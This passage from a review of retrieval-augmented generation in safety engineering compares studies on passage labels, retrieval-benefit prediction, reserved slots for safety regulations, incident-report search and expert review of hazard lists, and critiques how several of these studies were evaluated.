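
Later tests suggest that simpler labels do about as well. *Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) compared the existing headings above each passage with titles, summaries, keywords and questions written by a 7-billion-parameter model. An ordinary combination of word and embedding search found 5.5 percentage points more of the evidence in scientific papers with the model-written text than with the headings. The advantage fell to 1.5 points with a stronger embedding model and 0.4 with a reranker, both too small to distinguish from zero. Contextual Retrieval did about as well as the other model-written text but required 5.8 to 8.7 times as much input.

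Adding any text to a passage changes its embedding, so a heading might help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tested this by giving some passages headings from other documents. Real headings scored higher than these shuffled ones by 0.010 on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on scientific papers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The content of the heading matters, but the effect is small. Splitting documents at section boundaries helped more than adding headings.

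Labels could be more valuable in an engineering archive with many near-identical documents. When Mangla searched within one paper at a time, adding the headings had no detectable effect, possibly because headings mainly help to tell documents apart. A year label might have helped the retriever that repeatedly returned the wrong Treasury statement, but none of these studies tested labels for equipment, operating phase or edition.

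A program can also use labels to exclude everything that doesn't match, which is riskier than adding them to the text. Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested a search that first chose five sections and then looked for passages only within those. It scored 0.033 lower on Wikipedia and 0.015 lower on the papers than searching all the passages at once. For the papers, the five chosen sections included one with the evidence for only 17–20% of questions. An engineer who selects the correct hot plate from a menu would not miss the evidence this way, but a model that guesses the equipment from the query might.

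### A test on an electrical safety code

Ghosh and Mittal (2025), in *Advancing engineering research through context-aware and knowledge graph–based retrieval-augmented generation*, compared ordinary and contextual retrieval on the 2017 National Electrical Code. They illustrate the problem with a passage that gives a minimum burial depth of 24 inches for a cable. The conditions on voltage and location may be in the previous passage, so an engineer who sees only the number could apply the wrong rule.

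Practising engineers helped write the questions and reference answers, and an automated judge scored the responses from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.62 with ordinary retrieval and 0.83 with contextual retrieval. One question asked for the correction factor for a solar cable at 55 °C. The ordinary system used the wrong table and answered 0.70, while the contextual system found the correct value, 0.67.

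These results don't isolate the effect of the notes, because the contextual system also split the documents more carefully and had a model assess each retrieved passage separately. Some questions were also worded differently for the two systems. For example, the ordinary system received a question about a "correction factor" for four conductors, and the contextual system received one about an "adjustment factor". Ghosh and Mittal had found that questions closer to the code's wording got better answers.

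The judge also gave a high score to an answer with an important omission. One question asked how to protect two parallel conductors from excess current. According to the reference answer, neither may be overloaded if the other is accidentally disconnected. The ordinary system's answer didn't mention the disconnection and scored 0.26, partly for that reason. The contextual system's answer didn't mention it either, but scored 0.80. A tool could therefore score well on this test and still omit the condition that makes the rule necessary.

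### Removing old and general documents

Removing a superseded manual should prevent it from contradicting the current one, and removing general guidance should make room in the top-k results for specific passages. The medical studies give some indirect support, since retrieval worked better on the small cardiology collection than on the medical audit's much larger one. But the two studies differed in many other ways, and neither compared the same collection before and after a clean-up.

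Such a comparison would also have to count the relevant documents that the clean-up removed. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a retrieval competition, cleaned its document collection but protected the documents that the answer key marked as relevant. A safety team has no answer key to show which old documents it still needs. An old edition of a standard may still apply to equipment built under it, and an old accident report may be the only record of a hazard. Labelling old documents and leaving them out of the default search would be safer than deleting them.

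### Predicting whether retrieval will help

Even a well-prepared search can make an answer worse if the model didn't need it. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) tried to predict how much retrieval would help or harm the answer to each question. They defined the gain as essentially log(Q₁ / Q₀), where Q₁ is the quality of the answer with retrieval and Q₀ is the quality without it. The gain was negative, meaning retrieval made the answer worse, for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions.

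The tests used two open models, Falcon-3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B. Predictions based only on the question and general statistics about the documents barely correlated with the actual gain (roughly 0 to 0.1). A trained model that also read the retrieved passages reached correlations of 0.12 to 0.50. The best predictor compared answers written with and without retrieval and reached 0.45 to 0.89, but it requires the system to write both answers.

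Internal Prober, a method that takes less computation, reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything, once with the passages and once without. Its correlations were between 0.35 and 0.61. The table shows the results when this method determined whether Falcon used passages from a word-based search. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Choice | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
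|---|---|---|---|
| Never use retrieval | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always use retrieval | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Internal Prober decides | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Perfect decisions | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

Internal Prober did better than always using retrieval, although the gain on HotpotQA could be due to chance. It made the right decision for only 61% to 68% of questions. Its mistakes lowered the average score by 0.04 to 0.06 compared with perfect decisions. With a better retriever, some of the predictors did slightly worse than always using retrieval.

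An average does not show how often the system misses a hazard, which is the mistake that matters most in safety work. If the system wrongly skips retrieval, it may miss a warning that appears only in the manufacturer's manual. If it wrongly uses retrieval, the passages may cause the model to omit a hazard it would otherwise have listed. When the output is a hazard list, the system could generate one list with retrieval and one without, then merge them. A reviewer would have more false hazards to cross out, but neither mistake would remove a hazard from the merged list.

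Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, predict something different: whether a particular retriever will help a particular model on average across a whole task. They first measure how the model's score changes when they give it controlled sets of good and bad passages. They then count how often the retriever returns each kind of set, and combine the two:

predicted gain = Σ (share of searches that return set type s) × (average gain from set type s)

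Suppose complete evidence adds 40 points, partial evidence adds 15 and misleading passages subtract 5. A retriever that returns complete evidence 30% of the time, partial evidence 40% and misleading passages 30% would have a predicted gain of 12 + 6 − 1.5 = 16.5 points. A team can reuse the measured gains for every retriever it considers. For 14 retriever set-ups on HotpotQA, EviCast needed 96 model answers instead of 480, and its predictions were off by an average of 2.75 points.

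EviCast correctly decided whether to use retrieval in 9 of 10 varied tasks, in all 14 HotpotQA set-ups, and in 23 of 24 cases in a further test on three question sets. Many of these decisions were easy. In 16 of the 24 cases, a cruder version of the method was also right every time, although its predicted gains were much less accurate.

EviCast made two mistakes, both times advising against retrieval that would have helped. On one of these tasks, emotion recognition, following its advice would have lost 6.7 points. The mistakes follow from its rule, which recommends retrieval only if the predicted gain is clearly above zero. That rule is sensible when the main concern is wasted computation. A safety team whose documents describe hazards absent from the model's training data might instead turn retrieval off only if the predicted gain is clearly below zero.

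## Reports from safety engineering systems

Balu and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, compared the safety requirements that the same model derived with no retrieval, with ordinary RAG, and with a more elaborate retrieval system of their own. Most accounts of such tools, including this one, come from their developers.

### Requirements for a self-driving car

Safety experts had analysed Apollo's perception system, which detects and tracks other road users, and written requirements for it. Balu and colleagues turned these requirements into 58 question-answer pairs. Each question names a group of components, a known weakness and sometimes the condition that triggers it, and the answer states in one sentence what must not happen as a result. The document collection contained the rest of the Apollo documentation and several standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.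 ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as when a camera works as designed but produces poor images in rain.

The ordinary system retrieved the passages most similar to the question. In the other system, each document had its own agent, which could either search for individual passages or consult a hierarchy of summaries. A top-level agent picked three documents for each question. Each document's agent condensed the relevant material into a short text, and the system discarded the result if the document had nothing relevant. The system based its final answer on these condensed texts, not on the original passages.

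GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and judged them, in ten runs over the same questions. It scored how similar each answer was to the experts' requirement, whether the retrieved text was relevant to the question, whether the answer used that text, and what share of the answer's main points appeared in the text.

The agents' text scored much higher for relevance than the ordinary system's passages, but the answers were about equally similar to the experts' requirements in all three set-ups, including the one with no retrieval. Balu and colleagues suspect the questions were too easy, because GPT-3.5 could answer them from general knowledge.

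The form of the requirements may also have masked differences between answers. In the example the paper prints in full, the first 20 of the reference answer's 40 words only restate the question. Any answer that begins the same way will look similar to the reference, whatever it goes on to require. The ten runs don't help with this, since they show how much the scores vary when GPT-3.5 answers the same questions again, not how the scores would change with harder questions.

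### The camera in the rain

In that example, moderate rain degrades the camera's detection and tracking of obstacles. According to the experts, this must not lead to an incorrect estimate of the state of vehicles or other obstacles. The table paraphrases GPT-3.5's output.

| Set-up | Requirement | Similarity score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The camera pipeline must not detect, classify or track obstacles inaccurately or late | 4.5 |
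| Ordinary RAG | The pipeline must not rely on the camera alone and must activate another sensor | 3 |
| Document agents | The pipeline must not rely on the camera alone and must also use sensors such as radar or lidar | 4.5 |

Balu and colleagues prefer the last answer because it names sensors that Apollo has, a detail they think an engineer would find useful. They add that similarity scores don't capture such details. That seems right, because the judge scored two nearly identical answers 1.5 points apart.

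However, the extra detail replaced what the prompt was meant to elicit, a statement of what must not happen. Only the answer without retrieval includes one, while the other two prescribe a remedy. A car could switch on its lidar in the rain and still misjudge where a pedestrian is, which would satisfy the agents' requirement but violate the experts'. An engineer might reasonably want both the constraint and the remedy, but the answer without retrieval is closer to what she asked for.

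The paper also prints the text that each system retrieved. All three of the ordinary system's passages came from ISO 21448, and none mentions rain. One is about potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, terms that nearly match the headings in the question ("Known potential function insufficiency" and "Trigger condition"). The search seems to have matched the headings instead of the case. Balu and colleagues found more generally that ordinary RAG matched single keywords and tended to keep retrieving from one document, often not the most important one.

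These are typical general passages. If the headings caused the problem, leaving them out of the search and using only the words about the camera and the rain would be a much simpler fix than a set of agents. Balu and colleagues did not try this.

### Whether the agents found better text

The agents' retrieved text for the same question consists of two sentences, one of which matches the final answer word for word. The agents had already answered the question, and the last step copied one of their drafts.

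This makes most of the scores hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 found all three main points of the answer in the retrieved text, which was inevitable because the two were the same sentence. A false requirement would have scored just as well if an agent had invented it and the final step had copied it. The relevance score has a similar problem, because a draft answer to a question is nearly always relevant to it. In effect, the evaluation compared finished answers with raw passages from a standard.

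The trace also doesn't show where the radar and lidar came from. They may have been in the Apollo documents, or GPT-3.5 may have added them from its training data, since self-driving cars usually have them. To find out, one would have to examine the passages each agent was given before it wrote its draft.

The judge was not very consistent either. For the ordinary system's answer, it marked the statement as derived from the retrieved text but found none of the answer's three main points there. Using the same model to write and judge answers is also risky because it may rate its own phrasing higher. The study did not include a review by human experts, which was outside its scope, but Balu and colleagues expect that experts would prefer the agents' answers.

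The study is therefore stronger evidence of the problem than of a solution. It shows that an ordinary search over a mixture of standards and system documents can return only general text. The agents may well have fixed this, but summaries can also omit important information. In Liu and Liu's experiment with company reports, summarising piece by piece removed the warning altogether.

### Reserved places for safety documents

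The Apollo search returned a safety standard when it should have returned system documents. *RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem in offshore wind turbine maintenance. When a technician asks how to do a job, the manual's pages on that job closely resemble the question and the safety regulations hardly do, so the manual can take up all of the top-k results.

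Their remedy is to keep the safety documents in an index of their own. RAGuard sends each query to both indexes and takes a fixed number of passages from each, so that

K = k_know + k_safe

where K is the total number of passages, k_know the number from the technical index and k_safe the number from the safety index. However well the manual matches, it cannot take a safety passage's place. A variant called SafetyClamp fetches a larger pool of candidates, fills the reserved places and gives any that are left over to the best remaining passages from either index. With K = 10, for example, it might reserve four places for each index and leave two open.

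Walker and colleagues tested the search on 100 maintenance questions. For each question, they had marked the technical passage that answers it and the applicable clauses from two sets of regulations, one on work equipment and one on working at height. Technical recall measures how likely the search is to find the right technical passage, and safety recall measures how likely it is to find at least one of the applicable clauses. The table gives each method's best results with an embedding search.

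| Method | Places in the prompt | Technical recall (%) | Safety recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 10, unreserved | 92.5 | 9 |
| RAGuard | 3 technical, 7 safety | 53.5 | 92 |
| SafetyClamp | 5 technical, 5 safety | 79 | 95 |

The direction of the effect is clear, but the paper reports its size inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives the safety recall of the same three methods as 4.25%, 51.75% and 43.75%, and its headline claim of an increase to "more than 50%" fits these lower figures. It doesn't explain the difference.

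SafetyClamp reserved all ten places, leaving none over, so it should have returned exactly what RAGuard would return with the same split. But in the table, it had a higher safety recall with five places than RAGuard did with seven, which cannot happen if both take the top results from one index. The software probably differs from the description. Walker and colleagues also chose the best of 1,330 settings using the same 100 questions, which tends to inflate the result.

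The results were much worse when Walker and colleagues counted how often the search found every clause that applied to a question. RAGuard did this for 7% of questions and SafetyClamp for 6%. The gap between finding some clauses and finding all of them is expected. If four clauses apply to a question and the search finds each one half the time, independently of the others, it will find at least one clause for 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of such questions, but all four for only 0.5⁴ = 6%.

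Walker and colleagues tested only the retrieval, so these results don't show whether the answers improved. The prompt has separate sections for maintenance and safety passages and asks for a procedure followed by safety considerations, but they leave evaluation of the generated answers to later work.

Even so, the result matters for relevance filters. A clause that requires workers to check their harness before climbing applies to almost every job on a turbine, so its subject is as general as the advice to wear gloves in the hot-plate example. The law requires the check, so a complete answer to "How do I replace the hydraulic filter?" has to mention it, even though a relevance filter that tests only whether text helps to answer the question would be correct to remove it. A filter can distinguish the harness clause from the glove advice only if someone has decided beforehand what a complete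 answer contains. Teams that measure precision against the question alone will give a filter a higher score for deleting safety rules.

The seven places that RAGuard reserves for safety clauses pushed out many of the technical passages, and RAGuard fills those places even when no clause applies.

### Past accidents as context for new work

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that planners can use to check a work plan for missed hazards. The system searches 65,107 reports dating back to 1990 on incidents, injuries and lessons learned at US Department of Energy sites.

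HARNESS combines several methods that other researchers have tested separately. GPT-4o splits a complex query into parts and rewords each one, keeping only rewordings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. The system searches with all of them, removes passages with a similarity below 0.5, and reranks the rest with a cross-encoder. Other agents then extract hazards and controls, compare them with the plan, and match the proposed remedies to safety policies. Experts can correct the resulting report.

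To test the search, Das and colleagues took five work plans and had people label the documents found by six versions of the search. A combination of keywords, titles and reranking did best: of the 25 documents in its top five results for each plan, 23 were relevant. Searching by the plan's title alone found 22, only one fewer, and a plain embedding search found 17. The good result for titles agrees with the medical study that indexed patients' consultations by title.

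Precision was thus excellent, at 92%, but the top-five lists contained only 24% of the relevant documents on average. These figures imply roughly 19 relevant documents per plan, so a top-five list leaves out about 14. This may not matter if those 14 describe the same kinds of accident as the retrieved documents, but if one describes a different kind, retrieval never gives the model information about that hazard. The true share of relevant documents retrieved is probably below 24%, because nobody labelled documents that all six versions had missed.

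Das and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate 20 finished reports on a scale of 1 to 5. The average ratings were 5 for accuracy, 4 for clarity and usefulness, and 3 for completeness and specificity. The reports covered the major hazards but missed some that were specific to a facility.

Das and colleagues generated no reports without retrieval for comparison, so the perfect accuracy score does not confirm the paper's conclusion that retrieval prevents unsupported claims. GPT-4 also had only the work plan to judge by, without a list of hazards from experts, so its score of 3 for completeness is an impression and could be too generous. Das and colleagues leave measuring agreement with experts for future work.

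### Reports from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has a similar archive, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports differently. An analyst names an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and a language model writes a scenario that could lead to it and lists the contributing factors. The system then links the scenario to the most similar past reports, so the analyst can check whether anything like it has happened.

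Reports linked in this way can't distract the model, because it has already finished writing. But they can only support or undermine the scenarios that it wrote. The system also calculates how much precedent a scenario has. For p factors and an outcome t, the score is

π = Σₖ (number of k-factor combinations seen before with t) / (number of possible k-factor combinations)

with k running from 1 to p. Suppose a scenario combines icing and darkness and ends in an emergency landing. If past reports of emergency landings mention icing and mention darkness, but never both together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2.

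Scenarios that resemble past events score higher, but hazard analysis is partly a search for combinations that nobody has reported yet. Mascia and colleagues recognise this. One version of their system requires each set of factors to differ somewhat from every past event, and they describe the score as an aid to exploration, not a prediction. An analyst who sorted scenarios by score and read only the top of the list would still miss the most original ones.

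In nuclear power, general text has helped. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave the openly available model Gemma 4 31B 697 questions from the fundamentals exam that US reactor operators used to take. They retrieved passages from Department of Energy handbooks on subjects such as thermodynamics and reactor theory. The model answered 51.9% of the questions correctly without retrieval, 62.3% with passages of a fixed size, and 64.6% with passages divided according to the handbooks' structure.

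These handbooks are as general as the guidance that lowered scores on LabSafety Bench. They helped here, probably because the exam tests general principles and the regulator recommends these handbooks to candidates. The passages supplied information that the questions required and the model lacked. After Hwang and colleagues trained the model on similar exam questions, retrieval added only 2.0 to 4.2 points.

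However, on the 136 questions that include a figure, retrieving fixed-size passages lowered the untrained model's score from 71.3% to 62.5%, a loss of 12 questions. The score did not change with the other kind of passage. The retriever supplied only text, so it could add nothing to what the diagrams showed, and the passages may have distracted the model from them. The sample is small, and the model that Hwang and colleagues trained had no such loss. Still, many safety analyses start from a diagram, and a team that looked only at its average over all questions would have missed the drop.

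In another nuclear study, *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026), a judge marked 38 of 200 answers as correct although the retrieved evidence did not fully support them. The model had presumably filled the gaps from its training. Such additions are welcome in a hazard list, but a reviewer has to verify them by other means. The judge marked another 38 answers wrong, but 29 of these were well supported, and many differed from the reference only in wording or added detail. One gave the correct volume of a reactor component and then added the volume of a part of it. Like the similarity scores for Apollo, this suggests that automatic comparison with a single reference sentence is a poor test of a safety answer.

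*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility that runs nuclear plants, for searching filings to the province's energy regulator. This is not safety analysis, but the documents pose a familiar problem because filings from successive years look alike. The system restricts each search to the right exhibit and year before ranking results. The first version put 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of retrieved text in every prompt, and de Costa and colleagues report that answers could get worse as irrelevant text accumulated. The later version fetches about five passages at a time, and the model can then search again or read a whole document.

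### What developers can learn from their own systems

A developer's report can establish that a failure occurs. One trace is enough to show that a search about a camera in the rain can return three passages about terminology, and a count over 100 questions is enough to show that technical ranking can displace safety rules. Other teams can check their own systems for the same failures without relying on reported averages.

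Improvements are harder to establish in this way. Developers know their own system well and usually spend more effort on it than on the baseline. Balu and colleagues compared their agents with a search that used default settings, and Walker and colleagues compared reserved places with a search that had no safeguard for regulations. A slightly better baseline, with a cleaner query or a second search for regulations, might have closed much of the gap. Developers also choose the test cases, and usually there are few.

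Results that disappoint a system's developers deserve more weight, because the developers had an incentive to avoid them. RAGuard found every clause for only 7% of questions, and HARNESS received middling scores for completeness. Both of these disappointing results point to omissions, although the systems search different documents for different purposes.

Researchers have noted the shortage of independent tests. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work on language models in safety engineering as mostly case studies of single systems, which was one reason for building SAFARI. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) reports a lack of safety benchmarks with expert-checked answers and of controlled comparisons between retrieval methods. None of these systems' developers has measured whether engineers who use such a tool miss fewer hazards than engineers who don't, which is the question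 that matters most to a safety team.

### Where engineers check the work

Almost every developer recommends that an engineer review the output. How much this helps depends on what the engineer sees and when.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* explains the steps of its HARA Assistant. An engineer writes a short description of the system, and the tool turns it into a list of things the system should do. The engineer corrects this list before the tool proposes hazards, guided by categories from safety standards. The engineer then removes duplicates and irrelevant entries, and the tool suggests ratings for the remaining hazards.

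The early check is valuable because every later step depends on the description. In the hot-plate example, an engineer could make sure that the description mentions open containers before the system searched for sealed ones. The check takes very little effort, since she is reading a short text about a system she knows.

A related Fraunhofer tool, the Hazard Identification Tool, adds retrieved safety knowledge to the prompts and uses HyDE to find it. Its developers tried it on a limited example from collaborative manufacturing. The abstract of *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, a talk at a SafeTRANS industry event, reports that the tool produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took experts less time than a workshop, but that its list was less complete than the one experts made on their own. The abstract gives no figures. HyDE could have contributed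 to the gap by steering the search towards hazards the model would have generated without retrieval, but the developers don't report testing the tool without HyDE.

Checking a finished list is a weaker safeguard against omissions, because the list doesn't show what is missing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool in which an ordinary program creates four empty slots for every command, one for each of STPA's types of unsafe command (such as one that comes too late). The language model then fills them in. If the model produces no entry for a type, the engineer still sees the empty slot. She can review and add entries after every step.

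Slots of this kind make some omissions visible, but only in categories that somebody has thought to include. A laboratory version might have slots for fire, burns and inhalation, and the student's hot-plate answer would then have left the burns slot empty. A model could still fill a slot with something generic. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) lists generic content among the predictable failures in nuclear work, along with unsupported assumptions about the plant.

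*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for medical devices that, unlike the checks above, requires an expert to read the retrieved passages. Each hazard the model suggests comes with a record that lists the source documents, their versions and the assumptions made, and flags weak support, contradictions and possible duplicates. The expert then accepts, rejects, edits, merges or splits the entry, giving a reason for important decisions.

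In one example, the manufacturer of an infusion pump changes how the pump detects a blocked line. The system would retrieve the requirement for the alarm's timing, earlier failure analyses, test results and complaints about late alarms. The model might then propose that a delayed alarm could leave a patient without enough medicine. An expert who opens the sources can check whether they concern the current software or the previous version, which would catch many ambiguous passages.

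If the model adds a real hazard from its training, no document will support it, and the system will flag it as weak. A hurried reviewer might delete every flagged entry. In the hot-plate example, that would remove burns, the one hazard that none of the passages mentioned. It would be safer to treat a flag as a reason to look for a source.

The framework is still a proposal, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested it. Their planned evaluation is more thorough than most tests developers have run so far. They want to use devices whose documents are not public, so that the model cannot have seen them in training, and to compare the system's output with experts' own analyses. They would measure how many of the experts' hazards the system finds, how many of its claims lack support, and how long the review takes.

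The planned study compares a model with only a prompt, a model with retrieval, and the full framework with expert review. If the full framework did best, the improvement might come entirely from the experts. Having the same experts review the output of all three versions would separate their contribution from the framework's. The study could also test the review itself by deleting a serious hazard from a list before the experts see it and recording how many of them notice.
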